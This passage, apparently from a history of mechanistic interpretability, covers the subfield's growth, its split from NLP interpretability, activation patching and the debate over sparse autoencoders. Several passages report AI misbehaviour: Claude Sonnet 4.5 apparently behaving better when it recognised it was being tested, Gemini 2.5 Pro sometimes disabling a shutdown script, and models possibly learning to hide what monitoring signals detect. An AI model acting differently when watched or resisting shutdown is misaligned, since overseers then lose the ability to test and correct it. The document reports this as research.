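Nanda's own study of modular addition shows what was possible. He trained a one-layer model to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. At first the model only memorised its training examples, but after much more training it could also answer new ones. Nanda found that it had learned to treat each number as an angle, as on a clock face with 113 hours. Turning by one angle and then the other adds the two numbers, and passing the top of the clock subtracts 113, which leaves the remainder. When he deleted the parts of the computation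 that played no role in this explanation, the model sometimes did better.

The ICLR conference chose the resulting paper for a spotlight in 2023. People could therefore earn credit for work on small models, whereas Thurston thought his papers on foliations had left too little credit for others to earn.

Much of the best-known work used small models. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list eleven milestones between 2020 and 2023, and at least five involved toy models, other small networks or GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of an early OpenAI language model. GPT-2 Small played much the same role as the standard phages.

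Small models are useful mainly if what researchers learn from them also applies to large ones. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah says that the same circuits form even when networks differ in design and training data. *Zoom In* describes the evidence for this as only anecdotal. The induction head is the best example in favour of the claim, but patterns from toy models probably won't all carry over so well.

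### Chat groups

Olah's group invited readers of *Zoom In* to join its discussions on the messaging service Slack. Nanda later sent beginners to two groups on Discord, a similar service. One was for mechanistic interpretability, and the other, which was livelier, was run by the research group EleutherAI. Newcomers could ask questions and look for collaborators there, which was valuable because Nanda had time to mentor only a few people.

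Olah's group thanked three Slack members for detailed comments and mentioned that one of them had taken many of the ideas further. Bailey thanked another Slack group for feedback on his spreadsheet. So the chat groups produced some help and new work. It is harder to know whether they recruited many people, because no one has reconstructed who taught whom, as Kaiser did for Feynman diagrams. Messages on these services would be a good source for such a reconstruction, if researchers could get access.

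### Laboratories and companies

Unlike a chat group, laboratories offered newcomers a salary. In his essay, Amodei advertises jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team and mentions teams at several other large AI companies. The prospect of such a job may have drawn in people who never got one.

The author lists show how the work spread. *Zoom In* had six authors, all at OpenAI, and the 2022 induction-head report had 26, all at Anthropic. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues has 27 authors from at least 17 institutions, and only one author lists an Anthropic affiliation. In Mullins's terms, a cluster at one or two companies had become a specialty with jobs in many places. Survey organizers tend to recruit from different institutions on purpose, so this comparison probably exaggerates the change.

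Nanda's career is better evidence that the laboratories mattered. He learned the methods at Anthropic, released a public version of its tool after leaving, and now works at Google DeepMind. Without Anthropic's team, he probably would not have known what kind of tool was missing.

Start-ups now work on interpretability alongside the large companies. Goodfire, which specialises in it, raised $50 million, and Transluce, Simplex, Tilde and others work on related problems.

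AI companies have begun to use interpretability methods when they test models. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, in some cases using interpretability tools. In May 2026 Anthropic published natural language autoencoders, a method that turns a model's activations into readable text. When the company applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the text suggested that the model thought it was being tested in 16 to 26 percent of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1 percent of real conversations. These uses give new researchers a practical reason to join, but they came too late to explain the subfield's early growth.

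### Counting the papers

The table shows the results of a 2026 search of titles and abstracts on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before publication. The first column of counts covers mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing, an older technique that tests whether activations contain a given piece of information. The second covers phrases specific to AI safety, searched together so that each paper is counted once.

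| Year | Mechanistic interpretability | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 34 | – |
| 2021 | 69 | 351 |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 |

An earlier version of the search included the word "interpretability" by itself, which brought in papers from all over machine learning, and removing it cut the totals severalfold. The remaining figures depend on what people call their work. Barez and colleagues write that previously scattered research communities have increasingly adopted the name "mechanistic interpretability", so part of the rise is probably relabelling. The search also misses blog posts, and including them would raise the early figures most.

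Counts vary widely between databases. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found only 3 papers for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024 in Web of Science, which covers mainly published work. Both sources show a steep rise, but neither reliably measures the subfield's size.

### The boom in language models

Between 2021 and 2025, papers on mechanistic interpretability increased 9.5 times, while papers on AI safety as a whole increased almost 11 times. The subfield grew no faster than the field around it, which is a serious problem for any explanation based on good tutorials. Over the same period, papers on training models with human feedback, a method companies adopted for their chatbots, went from 25 to 1,777, so commercial demand can evidently increase research on a topic far more than a list of open problems can.

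The number of papers rose by only 17 percent from 2021 to 2022, despite Anthropic's first reports, and grew much faster after that. TransformerLens, ChatGPT and the list of 200 open problems all appeared in the last five months of 2022, so any of them could have started the acceleration.

A boom cannot fully explain this growth, because it did not help every subfield. Agent foundations lost momentum in the same years, although more people than ever were worried about AI. The number of Web of Science papers on explaining AI decisions in general roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024, from 934 to 1,963, while the much smaller count for mechanistic interpretability rose almost eightfold.

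Most plausibly, the boom supplied the people, and the software, small models and graded problems let many of them start work without waiting for a supervisor. The contagion model of Bettencourt and colleagues would also predict faster growth when the apprenticeship is this short. A better test would be to ask a sample of researchers what they read and used first, and what else they had considered working on.

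### Prestige and appeal

Anthropic's reputation probably helped too, since people pay more attention to a method when a leading AI company makes it central to its plans. But Olah began the work elsewhere, and the number of papers doubled between 2020 and 2021, though Anthropic's first report didn't appear until the last days of 2021. These counts are small and include papers on probing, so Anthropic's reputation may still have had a large effect later. It is also hard to separate the company's prestige from the usefulness of its work, because it produced both the induction-head results and the tool that TransformerLens was modelled on.

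Many people also find the subject fascinating. Nanda called induction heads "intrinsically cool", and said it offended him that programs could produce fluent English when nobody knew how to write such programs by hand. Others came to it hoping to detect whether a model is deceiving its users, which is hard to judge from its answers alone.

Fascination with how models work cannot explain why the field grew when it did. Researchers were already analysing the internals of neural networks in the 1980s and early 1990s, and between 2016 and 2019 many natural language processing researchers used probes to find out what information models contained. The questions were just as interesting then, but the models could do less and fewer people worried about what they might do.

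## The two interpretability communities: a case of fragmentation

The researchers who probed language models between 2016 and 2019 belonged to the natural language processing (NLP) community, which studies text and speech within computer science, and met at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). When mechanistic interpretability researchers turned to language models in 2021, they took up many of the same questions, often without reading the NLP researchers' work. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) give the fullest account of the split in *Mechanistic?*. Both come from the NLP side, and much of their evidence for the quarrel is social media posts, so their account is more reliable on how the older community felt than on how much work was wasted.

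### A community with its own workshop

By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing studies of how neural networks handle grammar. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and it immediately became one of the most popular at any ACL conference. In 2020, ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference. By then, NLP researchers had studied attention heads, single neurons and probes, and had argued at length about whether such findings explain a model's behaviour or merely correlate with it.

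Few machine learning researchers outside NLP were paying attention to its interpretability work. Saphra found that over three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. In computer vision, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's answer. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work on circuits from saliency maps, which researchers were starting to distrust. His approach was new to computer vision researchers. Once his group moved to language models, its work was much closer to what NLP researchers were already doing, but the group kept the name.

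### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found people using the term in four ways:

1. Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network. A probe doesn't qualify by itself, because it shows only that information is present.
2. Any research that describes a network's internals. This lets in probes but leaves out tests that only compare inputs with outputs.
3. Any research by the mechanistic interpretability community, whatever its method.
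4. Any research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

Some researchers want an even stricter definition than the first, one that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet this definition because they are only one part of such a path.

The third meaning caused the most trouble because it describes people rather than methods. Under it, two papers that use the same technique on the same model can be classified differently. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, wrote in 2024 that the distinction seemed to be mainly one of "the authors' social network".

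The two communities had different motives. Many newcomers came from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether, because they thought language models might threaten humanity and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. NLP researchers were more often interested in language, and they still use linguistics more. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that both communities had the same goal, AI safety, but this seems too simple a description of NLP researchers who started out by asking how neural networks represent syntax.

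### Activation patching

Activation patching is a way to find out which parts of a model matter for a particular answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with three runs of the same model:

1. Give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. It answers "Paris".
2. Give it "The Colosseum is in". It answers "Rome".
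3. Give it "The Colosseum is in" again, but replace the activations of one component, such as an attention head, with those saved from the first run.

If the third run moves the answer towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. Researchers repeat the third run for every component they want to test.

To measure the effect, they take the score the model gives "Paris" minus the score it gives "Rome". Calling this difference D,

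patching effect = (D in run 3 − D in run 2) / (D in run 1 − D in run 2).

Suppose D is 4 in the first run, −4 in the second and 2 in the third. The effect is then 6/8, or 0.75, so replacing this one component restored three-quarters of the difference.

Saphra and Wiegreffe credit two groups, one led by Jesse Vig and the other by Atticus Geiger, with first applying the technique to neural networks in 2020. Vig's group, which was studying gender bias in language models, took the idea from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for working out how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. The date is debatable, since *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists a 2019 paper among the earlier uses of variants of the technique.

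Neel Nanda's 2022 guide for newcomers, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, credited activation patching to a paper that Kevin Meng and colleagues had published that year on how models store facts. The guide classed the technique as mechanistic but Meng's paper as non-mechanistic. Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" from the rest of the field in its culture and research taste.

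This was a mistake, but nobody took the credit for themselves. Yonatan Belinkov, one of the founders of BlackboxNLP, was an author of both Vig's paper and Meng's, so the credit moved from one of his papers to another. Nanda corrected the error fairly soon, in a 2023 paper with Zhang that cites Vig's group in its first lines as the source of the technique.

The technique's many names made such mistakes easier to make. Researchers have called it causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis, and a search for one name can miss papers that use another. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) proposes treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms.

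The fragmentation also hurt the technical work. Meng's group had disrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the words that named the subject, while Vig's had swapped those words for similar ones, as in the Colosseum example. Zhang and Nanda found that this choice greatly affects the results. When they tested where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise produced a clear peak around the 16th layer, two to five times higher than with swapped words, where the peak was hardly visible. The two methods also picked out different attention heads in another task. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping because noise may push the model into states that never occur in normal use, though they call their evidence for this tentative. The method they recommend was already in Vig's 2020 paper. Some mechanistic researchers were also using it, so it was not entirely lost when the paper was forgotten.

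Researchers are still using the statistical theory behind the technique to find problems with it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) returns to causal mediation analysis and shows that the usual measurement mixes a component's own effect with its interactions with other components. A head that matters only when another head is in a certain state can therefore look useless, or more important than it is. More contact between the communities might have revealed this earlier, since Vig's group had started from the same theory.

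### Publishing on forums

Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers shared most of their work on blogs, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI alignment argued against publishing because they feared, as MIRI had, that it would help others build dangerous AI.

Publishing on forums was quick, but many NLP researchers did not know the mechanistic community existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe suspect that mechanistic researchers took NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest. Forum authors also had no NLP reviewers to point them to earlier work. Peer review would not reliably have solved this, though, because reviewers at a general machine-learning conference might not have known the NLP literature either.

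When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual venues, they tended to give three reasons: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. The first reason is the most worrying for a young subfield, because researchers who never read anyone else's work cannot know whom they should be talking to.

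### Learning the limits of probes twice

Probing is the clearest case of lessons being learned twice. Researchers train a probe to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's activations. By 2019, NLP researchers had identified two ways a good score can mislead.

One problem with probes is that a probe may learn the task by itself. If each word has a fixed list of random numbers, a probe can memorise which lists belong to nouns. In badly designed experiments, probes seemed to get more information out of random numbers like these than out of a trained model. NLP researchers responded by adding control tasks, which show how well a probe can do without help from the model. Another problem is that a model may contain information it never uses. To check for this, researchers can remove the information and see whether the model's answers change.

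Mechanistic researchers later adopted simple probes, along with newer tools such as sparse autoencoders. These tools can find information in a model that the model doesn't use, a problem NLP researchers had already met with probes. In 2023 Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". In 2024 researchers were urging the mechanistic community to test its tools by intervening on the model, much as NLP researchers had done with probes since 2018.

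It is hard to say how much harm this fragmentation did. Nobody has counted the duplicated projects, and some of the posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote are brief remarks that a result was "not new". One of the sharpest complaints may have been aimed at the wrong community. Belinkov wrote in 2023 that a paper had failed to engage with about five years of earlier work, but one of its authors was Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided". Researchers outside the mechanistic community evidently neglected NLP research too.

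Repetition can also be useful, since alignment researchers rarely replicate each other's work. But a rediscovery is a good check on the original result only if someone compares the two, which people are unlikely to do if they have never heard of the original.

### What the newcomers brought

Mechanistic researchers also added new ideas. NLP researchers had described individual attention heads with predictable behaviour, while mechanistic researchers explained, in their work on induction heads, how two heads in different layers work together. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that mechanistic researchers defended their work by saying that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave a deeper understanding.

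The newcomers also brought money and students. Charities gave millions of dollars in grants, and a professor at Cornell Tech observed that PhD applicants were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with making the whole field popular. This is probably a little generous, because ChatGPT would have drawn attention to language models anyway, but NLP researchers clearly saw an advantage in the name, and many began to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that students need advisors and funders need grant recipients.

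### Whether fast growth caused the split

Some of the habits that helped mechanistic interpretability grow also kept it separate from the other interpretability community. Popular tutorials usually began their account of language model research in 2021 or 2022, so beginners could start experiments within days but would not learn that earlier work existed. Chat groups and training programmes then introduced them mainly to other people who had read the same tutorials. In the contagion model of Bettencourt and colleagues, a shorter apprenticeship can only help a field, because the model includes how many people join but not what they know.

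This growth did not require the split. A tutorial could have included a page on probes and Vig's paper without delaying anyone much. The split also had other causes. Machine-learning researchers had overlooked ACL papers before the mechanistic community existed, and ACL's rules limited when authors could post and publicise preprints of papers under review, which would have put off people used to sharing results immediately.

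Visits between the two communities might have helped most. In phage research, the Paris and Caltech groups disagreed about dormant viruses, but their members visited each other and settled the matter within a few years. Mechanistic interpretability researchers and NLP researchers had much less contact of this kind before 2023.

### Attempts at reunion

BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to join a panel in 2023 and discuss the divide openly. On the panel, Nanda conceded that his community had made little effort to publish in specialised NLP venues, although it had started to submit to general machine-learning conferences. Belinkov publicly asked mechanistic researchers to send papers to BlackboxNLP. Established NLP researchers also began to speak at mechanistic interpretability meetings, and ACL dropped its restriction on preprints in 2024.

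The two communities have moved somewhat closer since then. In November 2024, Arthur Conmy, a mechanistic researcher at Google DeepMind, and two colleagues published a faster way to estimate patching effects at BlackboxNLP. Geiger, Nanda and Conmy all contributed to the 2025 list of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues. Nanda told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective.

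The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues goes furthest. Its authors include Saphra and other researchers from both communities. Its history of the subject covers the NLP work on probes and attention. It defines research as mechanistic if it studies a model's internals and uses interventions to support causal claims. This definition is close to the first of the four meanings, and Vig's 2020 paper would meet it.

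### Do citations now cross?

Nobody seems to have counted how often the two communities cite each other, so the evidence comes from individual papers. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) cites that year's BlackboxNLP proceedings. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the methods for non-experts, presents activation patching as an application of causal mediation analysis. The survey by Barez and colleagues cites both forum posts and ACL papers.

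But the survey also shows how easily credit gets lost. Its explanation of activation patching cites only Zhang and Nanda. Its reference list includes two 2019 papers by Vig, but not the 2020 paper that introduced the technique to language models. Readers can still find that paper through Zhang and Nanda, which cites it. A co-author of the survey also co-wrote the history of this mistake, so the omission probably has more to do with the habit of citing a convenient recent guide than with hostility between the communities.

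To count citations between the two communities properly, a researcher would sample mechanistic papers from each year and record what share cite NLP interpretability research from before 2021, then record what share of NLP interpretability papers cite mechanistic work. Shared authorship and a shared name would not be enough to show that the two communities read each other's work.

### The argument about insularity

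The same complaints have since come up about AI safety as a whole. In late 2025 Celia Ford argued in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that researchers had built a parallel system of training, funding and publishing that works quickly but gives ideas too little outside scrutiny. She used the NLP researchers' complaints as one of her examples. Transformer, a publication about AI, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the research Ford describes.

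The main defence is that peer review is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time when new models appear so often. This is a good reason to post results before review, but not to skip the earlier literature, since an afternoon's reading could save weeks of repeated work.

Transformer's readers also objected that the criticism was years out of date. One said that most participants in MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, now publish at a main conference. Another said that recruiters no longer look mainly within the old community. Neither gave figures, though the change is plausible. But Saphra and Wiegreffe had already pointed out that a paper at a general machine-learning conference can still overlook NLP research.

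The debate continued in April 2026 with Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which is mostly about politics and argues that the movement has excluded the public. That problem needs a different remedy from the split between research communities. Winning over voters would not make researchers read each other's papers, and the public could still distrust researchers even if two research communities merged completely.

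## Sparse autoencoders: was it premature lock-in?

While the two interpretability communities began to read each other's work, the leading mechanistic teams were concentrating on one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites activations as combinations of a few items from a learned dictionary. Anthropic published the first prominent result in October 2023. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it was deprioritizing SAE research and suggested that the field had invested too much in it.

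### One neuron, several meanings

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages requesting a page from a web server) and Korean text. Knowing that this neuron is active isn't enough to tell what the model has detected. The usual explanation, which Olah's group gave for image models, is superposition, meaning that the network represents more features than it has neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can take on several meanings even when there are enough of them for every feature.

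If the hypothesis is right, each feature has its own combination of neurons, and the hard part is finding these combinations without knowing in advance what they mean.

### How the method works

Let x be the list of activations in one part of the model. The SAE's encoder gives each item i in the dictionary a strength fᵢ, and its decoder uses the strengths to rebuild the activations:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

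x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here dᵢ is the item's direction, a list with one number per neuron, scaled to length 1. The encoder weights eᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ are also learned. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so an item is either off or has a positive strength. Training adjusts all these numbers over billions of examples to reduce

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many items at once, and λ sets how strong the penalty is.

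Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features. Korean text has the direction (1, 0), citations have (0, 1) and HTTP requests have (0.6, 0.8), so the first neuron responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests. On one input the activations are (3, 4). The SAE could rebuild them exactly from Korean text at strength 3 and citations at strength 4, or from HTTP requests alone at strength 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second.

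The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate strengths. In this example, the loss is slightly lower if the SAE outputs a strength of 4.95 instead of 5, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises. Researchers call this shrinkage, and several later designs try to remove it.

Training does not label the items in the dictionary, so a person or another language model has to read the texts that activate each item and guess what it stands for. Researchers usually call the items "features", which assumes that they match something the model uses.

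### The results that drew people in

Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of its activations, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. Its features included one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. To check such interpretations, they had Claude write a description of each feature or neuron and then judge from the description whether it would make a given word more likely to come next. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

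They also replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. This kept 79 percent of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and a run with the largest dictionary kept 94.5 percent. They warned readers to treat these figures with caution and admitted they had not found a satisfactory measure of whether an SAE was working.

The obvious doubt was whether the method would work on a model people actually used. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024). Their dictionaries had up to 34 million features, some of which responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures. For a short time the public could talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of the model in which Anthropic had amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

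The bridge feature was probably the best publicity SAEs ever had, but its name was misleading because it fits only the strongest activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes written soon afterwards, praised the work but pointed out that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

### How concentrated the work became

By then SAEs were central to the best-known teams' plans. Scaling them had been "a major priority" for Anthropic's interpretability team, according to *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Google DeepMind's team wrote in a progress update that its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. A group at OpenAI led by Leo Gao trained SAEs on GPT-4.

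Researchers also released dictionaries for others to use. In 2024, Gemma Scope covered Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama Scope covered an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Anyone could browse them on the website Neuronpedia. New designs also came quickly. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues dealt with shrinkage by separating the decision about whether a feature is present from the estimate of its strength. Barez and colleagues compare eight designs of SAEs and close relatives, and say that new ones appear faster than anyone can properly study the old ones.

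The rush into SAEs is harder to measure by counting papers, because the yearly counts for mechanistic interpretability combine SAEs with probing and everything else, and nobody seems to have published a separate count. SAEs did have their own survey paper by 2025.

A shared benchmark, SAEBench, came out only in 2025, after most of the main SAE designs. Until then, designers mostly competed to lower reconstruction error with the same number of active features. Progress on this was easy to measure, but Barez and colleagues report that it does not reliably make SAEs better at practical tasks.

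### The comparison with simple probes

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a task that mattered to people who had no interest in SAEs. They chose detecting whether a user's request is harmful, even when the user disguises it with a jailbreak. They used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 more from the same sources for checking. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that did not appear in the training examples. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters.

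They expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the activations, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to do so.

The opposite happened. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using only the best SAE feature could not fit the training data. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

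The SAE had lost relevant information, which was part of the problem. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the SAEs trained on chats. The model may also have no single concept of harmful intent for an SAE to find.

The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. An early version of the probe relied heavily on a feature for question marks, which led the team to realise that only the harmless examples contained questions. Fixing the data also helped the linear probe, so the comparison is a little unfair to SAEs.

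Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran similar comparisons on many datasets. On average, SAE probes did worse than a standard statistical method in every condition they tried, including those meant to favour SAEs. They had wanted SAEs to do better, and in a post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall being "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared each time they looked harder for a good alternative.

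These two results are less independent than they look, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. However, Apollo Research also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. The main result in favor of SAE probes came from Anthropic, where they were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a better kind of ordinary probe could generally match this sort of advantage.

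### Steering, random networks and repeated training

Researchers had also hoped to use SAEs to steer models, that is, to change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. SAEs did poorly on a steering benchmark built by Wu and colleagues. Barez and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that improving a model's instructions often works better than altering its activations.

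A practical case supports the same conclusion. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, apparently because the model could tell it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8 percent. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, SAEs did no better here than the simpler method of finding a direction.

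Another worry was that SAEs might find neat-looking features in anything. Bricken and colleagues had tested this in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their model, which destroyed what it had learned. The SAE still found features, but many responded to just one word, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. So the interesting features depended on training.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the SAEs should find. The SAEs recovered only 9 percent of them. Real activations may have a different structure, but artificial data that follows the method's assumptions ought to be an easy case.

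SAEs are also unstable. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting points, often share fewer than half their features. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. This makes it hard to claim that the features from any one run are the concepts a model really has. It also weakens many comparisons between designs, since two designs may differ less than two runs of the same design.

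Some faults come from the sparsity penalty. An SAE may have one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". The penalty is larger when both activate on "short" than when only one does, so the general feature can fail to activate there. Someone who relied on it to find every word starting with S would miss some, and the same could happen with a feature for deception.

### The defenders' replies

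Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought DeepMind's experiment tested the wrong claim. It tested whether a classifier works better when it relies on only a few understandable concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that do better on unfamiliar data. He also thought that if methods that don't use interpretability do well on a task, people should be less confident in interpretability as a whole.

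The DeepMind researchers partly agreed, saying they had become "a lot more confused" about whether even an ideal SAE should have won. But the probe result was only one of their reasons. SAEs had also failed at other tasks, such as making a model forget information, and the few successes seemed contrived. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not have been so hard to find something they did best.

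This second argument is stronger. Any one task may be unsuitable, but so many people who wanted the method to succeed are unlikely to have all picked unsuitable tasks.

The exchange also showed that people had hoped for different things. Some had wanted a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents that could be checked for danger. Marks had never expected that. He was happy to treat an SAE as a clever way to cluster activations, and thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, rough interpretability should already be useful. For someone with his expectations, the bad results of 2025 were only mildly disappointing.

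Marks's favourite application was removing an unwanted concept from a model when nobody has labelled data for it. In one experiment, he and his colleagues stopped a model from using gender when it classified biographies, by switching off the SAE features that seemed to be about gender. Someone later found that just deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, but he didn't accept that the idea was wrong.

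### Discovery and circuit tracing

Both sides agreed that SAEs are good for finding things nobody was looking for. Researchers have used them to find that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and to uncover a goal that another team had deliberately trained into a model. A linear probe can't do this by itself, because someone must first decide what it should detect.

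Circuit tracing is the most ambitious surviving use. It relies on the cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features capture both what a model's activations contain and what its MLP layers do. Each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. Researchers can replace all the MLP layers with these features and trace how the features affect one another as the model produces an answer.

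After the swap, an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the prompts. To make the two versions match exactly on a particular prompt, researchers hold the attention patterns fixed and add a correction at each layer. The resulting diagram explains part of the computation, but not why the model attended to the words it did or what the corrections contain.

Training also takes a lot of computing time. The transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters took about 3,844 hours on H100s, a type of high-end chip. Barez and colleagues found only a few applications so far and attribute this partly to the difficulty of training.

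### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In late 2025 Nanda's team made a general argument based on its disappointment. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts from a problem that matters for making advanced AI go well, then chooses a measurable "proxy task" on current models to show progress. It tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only if those fail.

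In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, without needing access to its activations, and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over finishing its work, it always complied.

Nanda's team blames the lack of such tasks for its slow progress on SAEs. In the six months after the 2023 result, the team learned little about whether SAEs could do what people hoped, because it was measuring reconstruction error. Nanda told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the subfield was probably dead.

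Gao disagreed in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay published shortly after the pragmatic one. He still wants to understand neural networks completely. He argues that researchers who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working. He compares outside tests to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, which gives a confusing picture that a proper debugger clears up at once.

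Gao also argues that researchers can measure progress in ambitious work. They can replace a model's real activations with ones predicted from their explanations and see how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

Gao's main evidence comes from a new approach, training small models with most of their connections removed. In 2022, an explanation of how GPT-2 Small decides which person's name should complete a sentence involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in all. For behaviours of roughly similar complexity, Gao's team needs only about six channels and neurons. But the team trains new models to be easier to understand, while the earlier study explained an existing one. Gao guesses that the approach will extend to existing models, and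 this claim most needs evidence.

One commenter replied that complete understanding is impossible because a model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind. The commenter added that if Gao would settle for merely good explanations, there was little difference between Gao's approach and pragmatic work. Another defended Gao, arguing that developers who use a simple signal to improve a model may train it to hide what the signal detects, and that a deeper explanation might be harder to evade.

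*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) also argues that requiring every project to beat less demanding methods that ignore a model's internals creates bad incentives. Studying those internals takes substantial resources, so the projects that survive may not be the ones that produce understanding. This is a fair warning about basic research but a poor defense of SAEs, because many of their supporters promised practical results.

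The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. The pragmatic essay says part of the field should do curiosity-driven science, and Gao wants good empirical feedback. Nanda commented on a draft of Gao's essay. Unlike the mechanistic and NLP communities before 2023, the two camps read each other's work before arguing about it.

### The six orientations of 2026

By November 2026, Barez and colleagues had divided interpretability research into six orientations. The last column gives their estimate of when each will have an effect.

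| Orientation | Aim | Main tools | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Make models safer without complete understanding | Steering, probes, tests of behaviour | Short |
| Ambitious | Explain completely how a model computes | Circuit discovery with increasingly strict checks | Long |
| Developmental | Explain how abilities and mechanisms form in training | Mathematics of learning | Long |
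| Across time | Predict and change what a model will learn | Tracking models during training and intervening | Medium |
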